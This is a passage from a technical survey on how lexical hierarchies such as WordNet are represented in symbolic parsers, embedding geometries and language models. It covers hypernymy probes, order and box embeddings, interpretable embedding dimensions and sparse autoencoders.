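WordNet's designers wanted it to reflect how people store words in memory. The evidence that people use strict hierarchies is mixed. In experiments that Miller and colleagues review, people confirmed "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird", although a taxonomy links both to "bird" in the same way. Miller and colleagues kept the hierarchy and suggested that reaction times might reflect how people use words rather than what the words mean.

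Disagreement about membership is harder to explain that way. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty college students decided on two occasions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed about clear cases, such as that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed with each other about intermediate cases such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions, but a taxonomy must either include the link from bookends to furniture or leave it out.

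In 1982 the psychologist James Hampton reported that people's category judgments are not always transitive. People tend to agree that a car seat is a kind of chair and that a chair is a kind of furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture. This is easier to explain if people judge by overall similarity to a typical member than if every category has defining features that all its members share. A car seat can resemble a typical chair in some ways and a chair can resemble typical furniture in others, so a car seat need not resemble typical furniture.

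Hampton's finding is a problem for WordNet's test for links because speakers can accept "An x is a kind of y" at each step of a chain and still reject the conclusion that follows by transitivity. If that conclusion is false, at least one of the links did not mean "every x is a y". Inheritance has a similar problem. *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree* (Sloman, 1998) reports five experiments in which people did not consistently apply a category's properties to the categories below it. Transitive inference is still valid, and there is little doubt that hobbies are birds, but a formally correct answer about furniture may surprise the person who asked, and checking links one at a time won't always prevent this.

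### Symbols that encode the hierarchy

A symbol such as hobby.n.03 doesn't show where its concept sits in the hierarchy. A program can't determine from the symbol alone that it is closer to falcon.n.01 than to hobby.n.01. This matters for a neural parser, which has to output the symbol even though its spelling and sense number are poor clues to meaning. Zhang and colleagues replaced such symbols with codes that give each concept's position in WordNet.

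They gave every link below a concept its own one-character label, and a concept's code is the sequence of labels on the way down from "entity". Zeros fill the rest of the code to make all codes equally long. For concepts with more than one hypernym, they kept only the first path, so a code can record only one of a piano's two categories. Their code for the falcon sense of "hobby" is n1222212113423100000000. Matched with WordNet's chain, it reads as follows, without the zeros:

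| Level | Concept | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | entity | n1 |
| 7 | animal | n1222212 |
| 10 | bird | n1222212113 |
| 11 | bird of prey | n12222121134 |
| 12 | hawk | n122221211342 |
| 13 | falcon | n1222212113423 |
| 14 | hobby | n12222121134231 |

A program can tell whether something is a bird by checking whether its code starts with n1222212113. With ordinary symbols, it would have to look up the chain of hypernyms.

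The levels also provide a measure of how bad a mistake is. The Wu-Palmer similarity of two concepts a and b is

2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

where c is the most specific hypernym that they share, and depth is the level in the hierarchy. For "falcon" and "hobby", c is "falcon" itself, at level 13, so the similarity is 2 × 13 / (13 + 14) = 0.963. The pastime is at level 9 and shares only "entity" with the bird, which gives 2 × 1 / (9 + 14) = 0.087.

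Zhang and colleagues trained networks on short sentences with hand-checked meaning representations from the Parallel Meaning Bank. They compared three kinds of symbol: the usual word with a sense number, WordNet's ID for the synset, and the new code. To score a parser, they broke its output graph and the correct graph into small pieces and measured the overlap. Exact matching gives no credit for a wrong concept, while soft matching gives partial credit based on Wu-Palmer similarity.

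On a separate challenge set of 500 sentences, they tested concepts that were absent from the training data. They excluded first senses, because WordNet usually lists the commonest sense first and a parser that always writes "01" would often be right by luck. The scores for unknown concepts are average Wu-Palmer similarities, so 1 would be perfect. These are the English results for byT5, the network that did best:

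| Symbols | Exact match | Soft match | Unknown nouns | Unknown verbs | Unknown adjectives and adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and sense number | 87.4 | 89.4 | 0.275 | 0.270 | 0.447 |
| Identification number | 86.3 | 91.2 | 0.391 | 0.289 | 0.410 |
| Taxonomic code | 86.6 | 91.8 | 0.421 | 0.313 | 0.432 |

The matching scores differ little for English. Repeated training runs varied by about two points, which is more than the gap in exact matching and about the same as the gap in soft matching. For German, the soft matching scores are further apart, at 88.6 for the codes and 82.3 for words with sense numbers. Soft matching somewhat favours the codes, since it measures distance in the same hierarchy that the codes encode.

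The gain on unknown nouns is larger, but about four-fifths of it also appears with plain identification numbers. Zhang and colleagues considered these numbers fairly arbitrary and could not say why they worked so well. A likely reason is that each number gives the synset's position in the database file, where related synsets are often close together. The numbers for "brew" and "beer", for example, differ only in their last three digits. Much of the improvement may therefore come from no longer copying the word. Misspelled nouns support this explanation. On a small set of them, the word-based parser scored 0.105 and the taxonomic parser scored 0.563.

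### Better mistakes

One challenge sentence is about a woman who went birdwatching and saw a hobby, a kind of falcon. The word-based parser chose the pastime, which had a similarity of 0.09 to the right answer. The taxonomic parser chose "big cat", which scored 0.67. For a sentence about a thrush in a forest, the word-based parser chose the infection and the taxonomic parser chose a pigeon. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the taxonomic parser "makes the best mistakes". But for another sentence about a hobby, it chose "lobby", which suggests that spelling still had some influence.

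A mistake with a high similarity score can still produce false answers. If a parser read the running example as "A big cat caught a swallow", a solver would correctly answer yes to "Did an animal catch something?" But it could not prove that a bird had, and it would wrongly prove that a mammal had. Wu-Palmer similarity also ignores direction, which matters for entailment. It gives the same score, 0.963, to reading "hobby" as "falcon", which loses some detail but supports no false conclusion about the catcher's kind, and to reading "falcon" as "hobby", which adds a detail that the text doesn't contain.

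The codes contain more information for a program than ordinary symbols do, but people can't read them. The parser therefore has a component that looks up each code in a dictionary and prints the matching concept. If the network produces a code that matches no concept, this component substitutes the concept with the closest code. This guarantees a readable symbol with a place in WordNet, whereas the word-based parser sometimes invented symbols such as "antennae.n.01". But the substitution can hide an error, so a person tracing a wrong answer would need to see the original code as well as the symbol that replaced it.

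Later work got better results without the codes. Zhang, Meng and Bos (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Semantic Parsing*, trained language models to write ordinary symbols, but first looked up every word of the sentence in WordNet and put the possible senses and their glosses in the prompt. On the same challenge set, the best model scored 0.74 for unknown nouns, compared with 0.42 for the taxonomic parser and 0.40 for the same model without the glosses. With the glosses, it chose the falcon sense of "hobby" in a sentence about birdwatching, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the connection between "birdwatching" and the word "falcon" in the gloss. The lower score without glosses shows that the definitions helped, but not which words in them mattered. *Integrating Symbolic Natural Language Understanding and Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2025) instead keeps a symbolic parser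 and uses language models to choose the senses.

Even the best model misread "pen", which can mean a female swan, as a writing implement in a sentence about a pen gliding across a lake. In other cases, the context didn't give enough information to determine the meaning. For example, a kite seen in the sky could be a bird or a toy. Some meanings are also missing from WordNet. The velvet scoter, a sea duck, has no synset, so no hypernym chain connects it to "bird".

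## Do embeddings contain a hypernym hierarchy?

WordNet has no entry for the velvet scoter, but a language model may still answer correctly that it is a bird, because people mention velvet scoters in the kind of text the model was trained on. The claim that the model's vectors contain a hierarchy could mean that people can decode the hierarchy from the vectors, that the model uses it to produce answers, or that the answers obey it, so that a model that classifies hobbies as falcons and falcons as birds always classifies hobbies as birds. All three are true of a program that follows the links of a stored taxonomy, but for a language model each needs its own evidence.

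### Typical hypernyms

Early researchers trained classifiers on labelled pairs of word vectors, such as those for "falcon" and "bird", to decide whether the second word was a hypernym of the first. This seemed to work well until 2015, when Omer Levy and colleagues examined two common versions, one that joined the vectors end to end and one that subtracted them. Both failed on five datasets, as Stephen Roller and Katrin Erk recount in *Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016). Levy's team showed mathematically that the classifiers were predicting how typical a hypernym the second word was, regardless of the first word, a problem researchers call lexical memorization.

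*Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) describes how a classifier trained on pairs such as dog–animal, cat–animal and cow–animal may learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal". It would then accept hobby–animal and sonnet–animal too. The usual remedy is to test the classifier only on words absent from its training pairs. Even this may not be enough, because similar words have similar vectors. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that classifiers learn which regions of the vector space contain typical hypernyms. A classifier that has seen "device" in training could therefore recognize "appliance" as a typical hypernym without having seen it.

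The same doubt applies to later probes. Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, trained a probe to decide which word in a WordNet pair was the hypernym. The probe scored 0.916 with word2vec vectors learned from news text and 0.926 with vectors learned from random walks through WordNet itself, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Klubička and Kelleher included every pair in both orders to discourage memorization. But every test pair was a real hypernym pair, so a probe could succeed by estimating how general each word is and choosing the more general one. The scores therefore show that the vectors contain information about generality, but not that they place "falcon" under "bird" rather than "vehicle".

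### Building a hierarchy into the geometry

Another approach is to choose a geometry in which the relation between vectors has the right logical properties from the start. Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, represented each concept by a list of nonnegative numbers. In their scheme, x is a kind of y if

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every coordinate i

General concepts lie near the origin, and the origin itself is above everything else. For example, "bird" might be (1, 2), "falcon" (3, 2), "hobby" (4, 3) and "swallow" (1, 5). Falcons, hobbies and swallows are then all birds, and hobbies are falcons but swallows are not. The proof of transitivity takes one line:

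If xᵢ ≥ yᵢ and yᵢ ≥ zᵢ for every i, then xᵢ ≥ zᵢ for every i.

If a program that applies this test accepts hobby–falcon and falcon–bird, it must also accept hobby–bird. This holds however badly training places the points, but the links the program accepts may be false.

The guarantee also depends on applying the test exactly. Training penalizes each known link that the vectors violate. *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings* (2018) gives the penalty as ‖max(0, y − x)‖², which is zero only if the order holds. Training is meant to make the violations small, and *HyperLex* (2016) accordingly describes the result as an approximate order embedding. Suppose that a program accepts links with penalties up to 0.005, and that "hobby", "falcon" and "bird" have the values 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 in one coordinate and satisfy the order in all the others. The penalty is 0.0025 for hobby–falcon and for falcon–bird,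 but 0.01 for hobby–bird, so the program rejects hobby–bird even though it follows from the two links the program accepts.

Order embeddings also can't represent two concepts as having no members in common. As *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (2018) explains, each point can stand for a region, in this case all the points below it in the order. Any two of these regions overlap. In the example, (4, 5) is below both "hobby" and "swallow", although no bird is both. Box embeddings avoid this by giving each concept a lower and an upper limit in every coordinate, so concepts with no members in common can have boxes that don't overlap. One concept is a kind of another if its box lies entirely inside the other's box, and this relation is also transitive.

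Boxes can also represent partial containment, which is not transitive. If 95% of the "bird" box lies inside the box for flying things, the probability that a bird flies is 0.95. The "penguin" box can lie wholly inside "bird" and still fall in the other 5%. This result is sensible for penguins, but if a program accepts any overlap above 90% as a hypernym link, its links are no longer guaranteed to be transitive.

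Hyperbolic embeddings use a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. General concepts usually lie near the centre and specific ones further out. The curvature makes a tree easier to fit into a few dimensions, but it doesn't guarantee transitivity if a program identifies hypernyms by their distance, because two short steps can add up to a long one. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean rank of 1.26 and a mean average precision of 0.927 for the best earlier hyperbolic embedding of WordNet's mammals, where a perfect embedding would score 1 on both.

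Anabalón and colleagues took their geometry from the theory of relativity. They gave each concept a position in space and a time, and required it to come later than its hypernym by more than the distance between them. This relation is transitive, so if z follows y and y follows x in this way, z also follows x, because the time differences add up and the distance from x to z can't exceed the sum of the other two distances. The resulting three-dimensional embedding reproduced the mammal hierarchy exactly, and did the same for 82,115 WordNet nouns after they had kept only one chain of hypernyms for each. But a concept can also follow unrelated concepts in this way, so their program recovers each chain by taking the nearest earlier point as the hypernym and repeating the step from there. They also moved misplaced points until every chain matched WordNet, so the finished embedding in effect stores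 the taxonomy as coordinates.

Like WordNet, all these geometries need a separate entry for each sense of a word. If "hobby" had a single point below both "bird" and "pastime", a program would conclude that every hobby is both.

### Geometry that nobody designed

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Kiho Park and colleagues (2025), reports signs of a hierarchy in language models' vectors, although designers don't normally impose one. Park and colleagues studied unembedding vectors, which a model uses at the last step to score each token as a possible continuation. In their account, the vector for a specific concept is the vector for the general concept plus a perpendicular vector that makes it more specific.

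*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this proposal, which is that changing "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing whether the thing is an animal. The table illustrates this with made-up vectors. An inner product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

| Concept | Vector | Inner product with "animal" | Inner product with "bird" |
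|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| bird | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| fish | (2, −1, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| falcon | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 5 |

All four concepts score 4 for "animal", and only "bird" and "falcon" score 5 for "bird". The inner products therefore work as tests of membership.

These tests work along a whole chain only if each refinement is at right angles to every more general concept, not only to the immediate hypernym. Suppose that "bird" is (1, 0), "falcon" is (1, 1) and "hobby", a kind of falcon, is (0, 2). Each refinement is at right angles to the concept directly above it, but the inner product of "hobby" and "bird" is 0, so "hobby" has no component in the direction of "bird". The measurement that Nava and Wyart repeat from Park's work compares each concept only with its immediate hypernym, so even a perfect result would not establish transitivity.

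Nava and Wyart argue that this geometry comes from simple word statistics. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur near each other in text. If d is the number of links between two concepts, they estimate the strength of this tendency as

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

Their small example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". The formula gives 0.57 for "bird" and "animal" (one link apart), 0.17 for "bird" and "fish" (two links) and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower" (four links).

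Word2vec in effect compresses a table of the values of f for every pair of concepts into its strongest patterns, which become the coordinates of the vectors. A pattern assigns a number to each concept. Multiplying the table by a pattern replaces each concept's number with a weighted sum of all the concepts' numbers, where each weight is the value of f for that pair. If the result is the original pattern times a constant, the pattern is an eigenvector of the table, and the constant is its strength.

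Take +1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for everything else. The new value for "bird" is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, and the value for "fish" is −1.80. Every other concept is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so the two contributions cancel. The pattern survives with strength 1.80. A split between animals and plants survives in the same way but is stronger, because the concepts on each side reinforce one another. The formula gives these as the four strongest patterns (only the signs are shown):

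| Strength | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 2.71 | 0 | − | + | − | − | + | + |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | − |

The broad split between plants and animals is therefore stronger than the finer ones. Nava and Wyart proved that broader splits are at least as strong as finer ones in any balanced binary tree of this kind. They then sampled many small trees from WordNet and found that word2vec vectors and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, both matched the predicted patterns much better than vectors with shuffled labels did.

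Nava and Wyart also built vectors from the formula alone, without a language model, and applied Park's test. The refinements were nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, as they were in Gemma. This is good evidence that a model can end up with this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies. It doesn't show whether a model uses the geometry. It also doesn't show where "hobby" would go, since they left ambiguous words out of their analysis.

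### Reading and changing the hierarchy in a running model

Unembedding vectors are the same in every sentence. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked instead at the vectors that four models compute in their middle layers. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they estimated a linear map

R(s) = Ws + b

which takes the vector s for a lower item, such as "Osaka", to a later layer's vector for the item above it, such as "Japan". Each map needed only eight training examples. By running it backwards, they obtained a direction for every possible parent, and they predicted the parent whose direction had the largest inner product with the child's vector.

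They used the same directions for interventions. Given the text "Paris is part of", for example, they would subtract the direction for France from the vector for "Paris" and add the direction for Germany. The intervention succeeded if the model then considered "Germany" more likely than "France". The table compares two of the models on the same test items:

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B: correct parent | Llama 3.1 8B: successful interventions | Qwen3 14B: correct parent | Qwen3 14B: successful interventions |
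|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organizations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

Organisms are the closest of these domains to the hobby example, because locations are linked by "part of" rather than "is a kind of", and the links for people mostly join individuals to occupations. For organisms, the correct parent was slightly easier to decode from Qwen than from Llama, but interventions worked far less often in Qwen. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind Qwen's predictions may not be linear. If so, Qwen might still use a hierarchy that these directions don't capture.

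A map trained on one domain could often decode parents in another, but interventions across domains succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. This is further evidence that a model does not always use the information that can be decoded from it. In domains other than research topics, interventions on Llama within a single domain succeeded about 50% to 65% of the time, which suggests that its predictions depend partly on the decoded directions.

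For Llama, the maps correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans (whales and their relatives) but then, one level up, among fish. This error could not occur in a taxonomy that correctly stores cetaceans under mammals, because anything placed among cetaceans would also be placed among mammals. Sakata and colleagues used a separate map for each level, and nothing forces the maps to agree. The maps also placed the Chinese city of Leping in India and then in Eastern Asia, which is the right region for Leping but the wrong one for India.

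Sakata and colleagues tested only links that Llama had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice quiz, so these failures may come from the maps and don't show that Llama classifies dolphins as fish. Still, a person who used the maps to explain an answer could get a chain of hypernyms that contradicts both the taxonomy and the model's own answers.

### Generalizing to new cases

If a model uses a hierarchy, a fact about one member of a category should affect its predictions about the others. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Taxonomies* with invented words, so that the models could not have learned the facts elsewhere. They made up eight things whose properties followed a three-level tree and mixed sentences about them into the ordinary training text of small language models. One of them, the "bisder", also had a property that the text never mentioned for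 its nearest relative in the tree, the "ruper".

After training, the models assigned this property a higher probability for the ruper than properties that more distant things had in the text. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties that defined the categories. In the billion-parameter model OLMo 2 1B, they also recovered the whole tree by clustering the vectors. Since the models had only learned to predict text, this is strong evidence that they can form a hierarchy unaided and that it influences what they predict.

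In WordNet, members inherit properties from their category, whereas these models extended a property from one member to another, which is often reasonable but can be wrong. The preference faded after the sentences about the invented things stopped, and a few contrary examples in a prompt could override it. Larger models showed a weaker preference when they received the same amount of data. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize the individual facts quickly and so have less need for categories.

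In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hierarchy learned from text carries over to pictures. They connected a language model to an image encoder that had never trained on text, and trained only the connection between them. In training, the system learned to recognize crows, parrots and other specific things, but it never saw a picture labelled with any of the 53 hypernyms in the test. They then asked it questions such as "Is there a bird in this image?"

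With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the system scored 78.4 on a measure that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. In experiments with smaller models, performance fell close to chance when Xu and colleagues replaced the language model's learned representations with random ones, so the knowledge that crows are birds must have come from the language model.

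Xu and colleagues next scrambled the pictures so that, for example, "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus. The system's score fell to 50.0. A program that applied the rule "if it is a crow, it is a bird" would have been unaffected, because it would have called the kayaks birds. When they shuffled the labels only within categories, so that "crow" might go with penguins, the score was 79.8, about the same as with the correct labels. The system could apply its knowledge of hypernyms to pictures only when the members of a category looked alike. This is more like the early classifiers' reliance on regions of the vector space than like a proof that goes from "crow" to "bird".

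### Consistent answers

A model can encode every link in a hypernym chain and still answer inconsistently. BERT, the 2018 model from the entailment tests, was good at supplying hypernyms for nouns. But Klubička and Kelleher note that Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found in 2020 that BERT often changed its answer when the wording changed slightly.

In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) examined consistency along chains of hypernyms. He trained RoBERTa, a 2019 model, to judge how plausible simple events are, then replaced the words in each event with increasingly general ones from WordNet. Such a model might be inconsistent, for example by judging it plausible that a person breathes but not that a dentist does.

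Plausibility can rise and then fall along a hypernym chain. "A bird flies" is more plausible than "a penguin flies" or "an animal flies". But Porada reasoned that there should normally be only one such peak, so he counted how often a score was higher or lower than both of its neighbours. This happened for 52% of RoBERTa's scores on one set of events and 51% on another. If the scores were in random order, it would happen for about 67%, so RoBERTa was only somewhat more consistent than chance. These experiments first appeared in 2021, and current models would probably do better, but the way they produce answers doesn't rule out the same kind of inconsistency.

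Porada removed the inconsistency by adding a stored taxonomy. His program looked up all the hypernyms of the words in an event, had RoBERTa score every combination, and kept the highest score. The extra peaks and dips disappeared. Agreement with people's judgments, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.64 to 0.67 on one set and from 0.67 to 0.74 on the other. However, taking the highest score applies every general judgment to all the specific cases, including the exceptions. A person giving birth is plausible, so the program must score a man giving birth as at least equally plausible.

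## How far can an answer be traced through a distributed representation?

A reader of the hobby proof can say what any line means, because a symbol such as Falcon stands for the same thing wherever it occurs. Tracing an answer through a language model in this way requires parts of its vectors with their own meanings. The usual ways of training word vectors leave single coordinates, the obvious candidates, almost entirely arbitrary.

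### Why a coordinate need not mean anything

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The table gives made-up vectors of length 5 for three words, before and after a rotation of about 53 degrees, which turns each (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

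| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| falcon | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| swallow | (3, 4) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
| stamp | (−3, 4) | (−5, 0) |

The similarity of "falcon" and "swallow" is 0.96 before and after the rotation. For "falcon" and "stamp" it stays at 0, and for "swallow" and "stamp" at 0.28. Someone who saw only the original vectors might label the first coordinate "bird", since it is positive for both birds and negative for the stamp. After the rotation, neither bird has a positive first coordinate, and the second coordinate looks like the bird coordinate.

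This works in any number of dimensions. A rotation multiplies every vector by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so

(Qu) · (Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u · v

Lengths stay the same for the same reason, so all the cosines do too. *Word Embeddings* (2020) explains that each run ends in a random orientation because training starts from random numbers. Coordinate 57 in one run may therefore be unrelated to coordinate 57 in the next.

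Training can leave even the similarities undetermined. Word2vec and GloVe, another popular method, learn two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that the training objective depends only on the inner products between the two sets. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving the first coordinate of every neighbour vector leaves those products unchanged, so the new vectors solve the training problem equally well. But in the example, this change turns "falcon" into (8, 3) and "stamp" into (−6, 4), and their similarity drops from 0 to −0.58.

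Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in simple models of the kind used in recommendation systems, and expected deep networks to be affected at least as much. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from how people train the vectors. If every vector must have length 1 throughout training, a coordinate can't be stretched without changing the length of some vectors, at least when the vectors are varied enough. Normalizing the vectors afterwards doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed the angles. Fixing the length during training answers the objection to cosine similarity, but rotating the vectors doesn't change their length, so the coordinates remain as arbitrary as before.

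### Choosing dimensions that people can read

Arbitrary coordinates can still contain information. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, compared 110 categories of words with the 300 dimensions of a set of GloVe vectors. Words for jobs averaged 0.44 on dimension 57, while the whole vocabulary averaged −0.05, so that dimension is related to jobs. Words for jobs also averaged 0.38 on dimension 221, but the average for the whole vocabulary was nearly as high, so that dimension does little to distinguish them. Overall, the study found that meaning is spread widely and unevenly over the dimensions.

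Rotating a set of word vectors doesn't change how similar they are to each other, so researchers can look for a rotation that makes the axes easier to interpret. One measure of an axis's interpretability depends on how similar the words with large values on it are. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) proves that the average of this measure over all axes is the same for every rotation, so making some axes clearer makes others less clear. This trade-off may still be worthwhile, and the measure doesn't necessarily agree with human judgment.

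*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) uses independent component analysis, a statistical method for finding axes along which the values are as independent as possible. When vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is a sum of products, one for each axis, so a reader can see which axes made two words similar. This breakdown depends on the choice of axes. In the made-up example, the similarity of "falcon" and "swallow" is 0.48 + 0.48 before the rotation and 0 + 0.96 after it.

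Another way to fix the axes is to require most coordinates to be zero, because rotating a vector with many zeros usually leaves it with few. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) does this with an autoencoder, a network that must reproduce its input after converting it into another form. The autoencoder converts word vectors with 300 coordinates into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero. The paper excludes negative numbers because people describe things by a few properties they have, rather than by properties they lack, such as Pittsburgh not having a Statue of Liberty.

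In the original word2vec vectors, one of the strongest dimensions for "mathematics" was also strong for "leukemia", "enterprises" and "wingspan". In the new vectors, a strong dimension for "mathematics" grouped it with "theorem" and "equations". The word "remote" had separate dimensions for villages, for mountainous country, and for buttons and keyboards. Settings that made the dimensions more coherent also made the reconstruction less accurate.

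These methods leave people to work out what each dimension means. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, instead started from 1,468 pairs of opposites. Subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" gives a direction, and their program writes each word's vector w as a weighted sum of such directions:

w = e₁d₁ + e₂d₂ + … + e₁₄₆₈d₁₄₆₈

The weights e are the new coordinates, so each has a label from the start. But 1,468 directions in a space of 300 dimensions allow infinitely many sets of weights, and the program takes the set with the smallest sum of squares. The value of "hobby" on the scale from cold to hot therefore depends partly on which other pairs are on the list. Mathew and colleagues also warn that the weights become unreliable when the number of pairs is close to the number of original dimensions. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting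 Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, add a term to GloVe's training that ties each dimension to a concept from Roget's Thesaurus, so the finished vectors don't need to be converted.

In a vector for a whole text, each dimension can be the answer to a yes/no question. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced such vectors to predict brain activity in people listening to or reading language. The hobby sentence might get a 1 for "Is it about animals?" and a 0 for "Is it about politics?" Two texts are similar if they have the same answers to many questions, and a person can read those questions.

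*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, November 2026) arranged questions in four levels, with 3,462 on the third and 13,914 on the fourth. The fourth level gave only slightly better results than the third but left much more to read. Oda and colleagues reduced the reading by replacing each specific question with a more general one that it entails, much as a taxonomy replaces "hobby" (a small falcon) with "bird".

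However, the answers are hard to trace. To save computing time, small models predict them from an ordinary, unreadable embedding of the text. Oda and colleagues got the best results when they counted an answer as "yes" if its predicted probability was above about 0.3, so some answers were counted as "yes" even though "no" was more likely. A person can see that two texts both have a 1 for "Is it about animals?" but not why either text got it.

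A list of properties also doesn't record who caught whom. *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* (Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that can. For each word, the network chooses (approximately) one of 100 symbols and one of 20 roles, none of which has any meaning before training. It then multiplies each number in the symbol's vector by each number in the role's vector. The products depend on the role, so "hobby" as catcher can have a different representation from "hobby" as the thing caught.

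Some of the learned roles resembled grammatical categories. Of the words that strongly activated role 9, 96% were determiners, such as "the" and "its". Of the words assigned to role 17, 82% were verbs or adjectives, but only 4% of verbs were assigned to that role, so using it to find verbs would miss nearly all of them. The network found the exact answer to 66.6% of test questions, compared with 67.1% for a similar network without symbols and roles. The network in that comparison, with 600 symbols and 100 roles, was larger than the one Palangi and colleagues interpreted, so the result is only indirect evidence that the interpreted version would have done as well.

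Saba (2024), in *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'*, argues that distributed networks can't be explained at all. One reason Saba gives is that explanation is inference in reverse and a network's computations can't be inverted. This doesn't seem right, because a trace needs only a record of the steps. Nobody can recover the premises of the hobby proof from its last line either, but the solver recorded them, and a program can likewise save every intermediate vector in a language model. Saba's other reason, that the saved numbers have no meanings attached, is harder to answer. Saba proposes building word vectors with named entries, such as the properties and activities that go with "book". But a language model supplies these entries by filling in blanks, so their origin is as hard to trace as before.

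### Sparse autoencoders for language models

A language model computes a new vector for "hobby" in every layer and every sentence. Each layer contains a small neural network whose individual coordinates, called neurons, are less arbitrary than those of word vectors. This is because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the coordinates would change the result. But a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

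Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for separating such directions. They work on the same principle as the autoencoder for word vectors, but usually with many more features than the model's vector has coordinates. In the basic version, the encoder turns a vector x into feature activities z, none of them negative, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
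x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W and the vectors b contain the numbers to learn, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity, with λ setting the balance between them.

For example, suppose the model's vector is (3, 4) and the decoder has directions for "bird" at (1, 0), "training" at (0, 1) and "falconry" at (0.6, 0.8). The sum 3 × bird + 4 × training reproduces the vector exactly, and so does 5 × falconry. The penalty is 7λ for the sum and 5λ for the single feature, so training the autoencoder favours "falconry". If the autoencoder had no direction for falconry, it would represent the same vector with "bird" and "training".

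A person or another language model labels each feature later, after looking at texts in which it is active. The part of x that is missing from x̂ gets no label, and a trace that uses only the features leaves it out.

### Probes and swaps

Even a feature with a good label may play no part in the answer. The same is true of any information a probe can read from the vectors. A powerful probe can also learn the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed testing each probe on a second task with arbitrary answers, in which every word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Language models are not trained to represent these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag.

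A linear probe and a small neural network both identified about 97% of parts of speech correctly from the vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model. On the random tags, the linear probe scored about 71% and the neural network about 93%. Because the neural network did nearly as well on random tags, its success with parts of speech is weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo's vectors encode them. A "bird" probe on the hobby sentence would need a similar comparison, with random groups of animals in place of birds.

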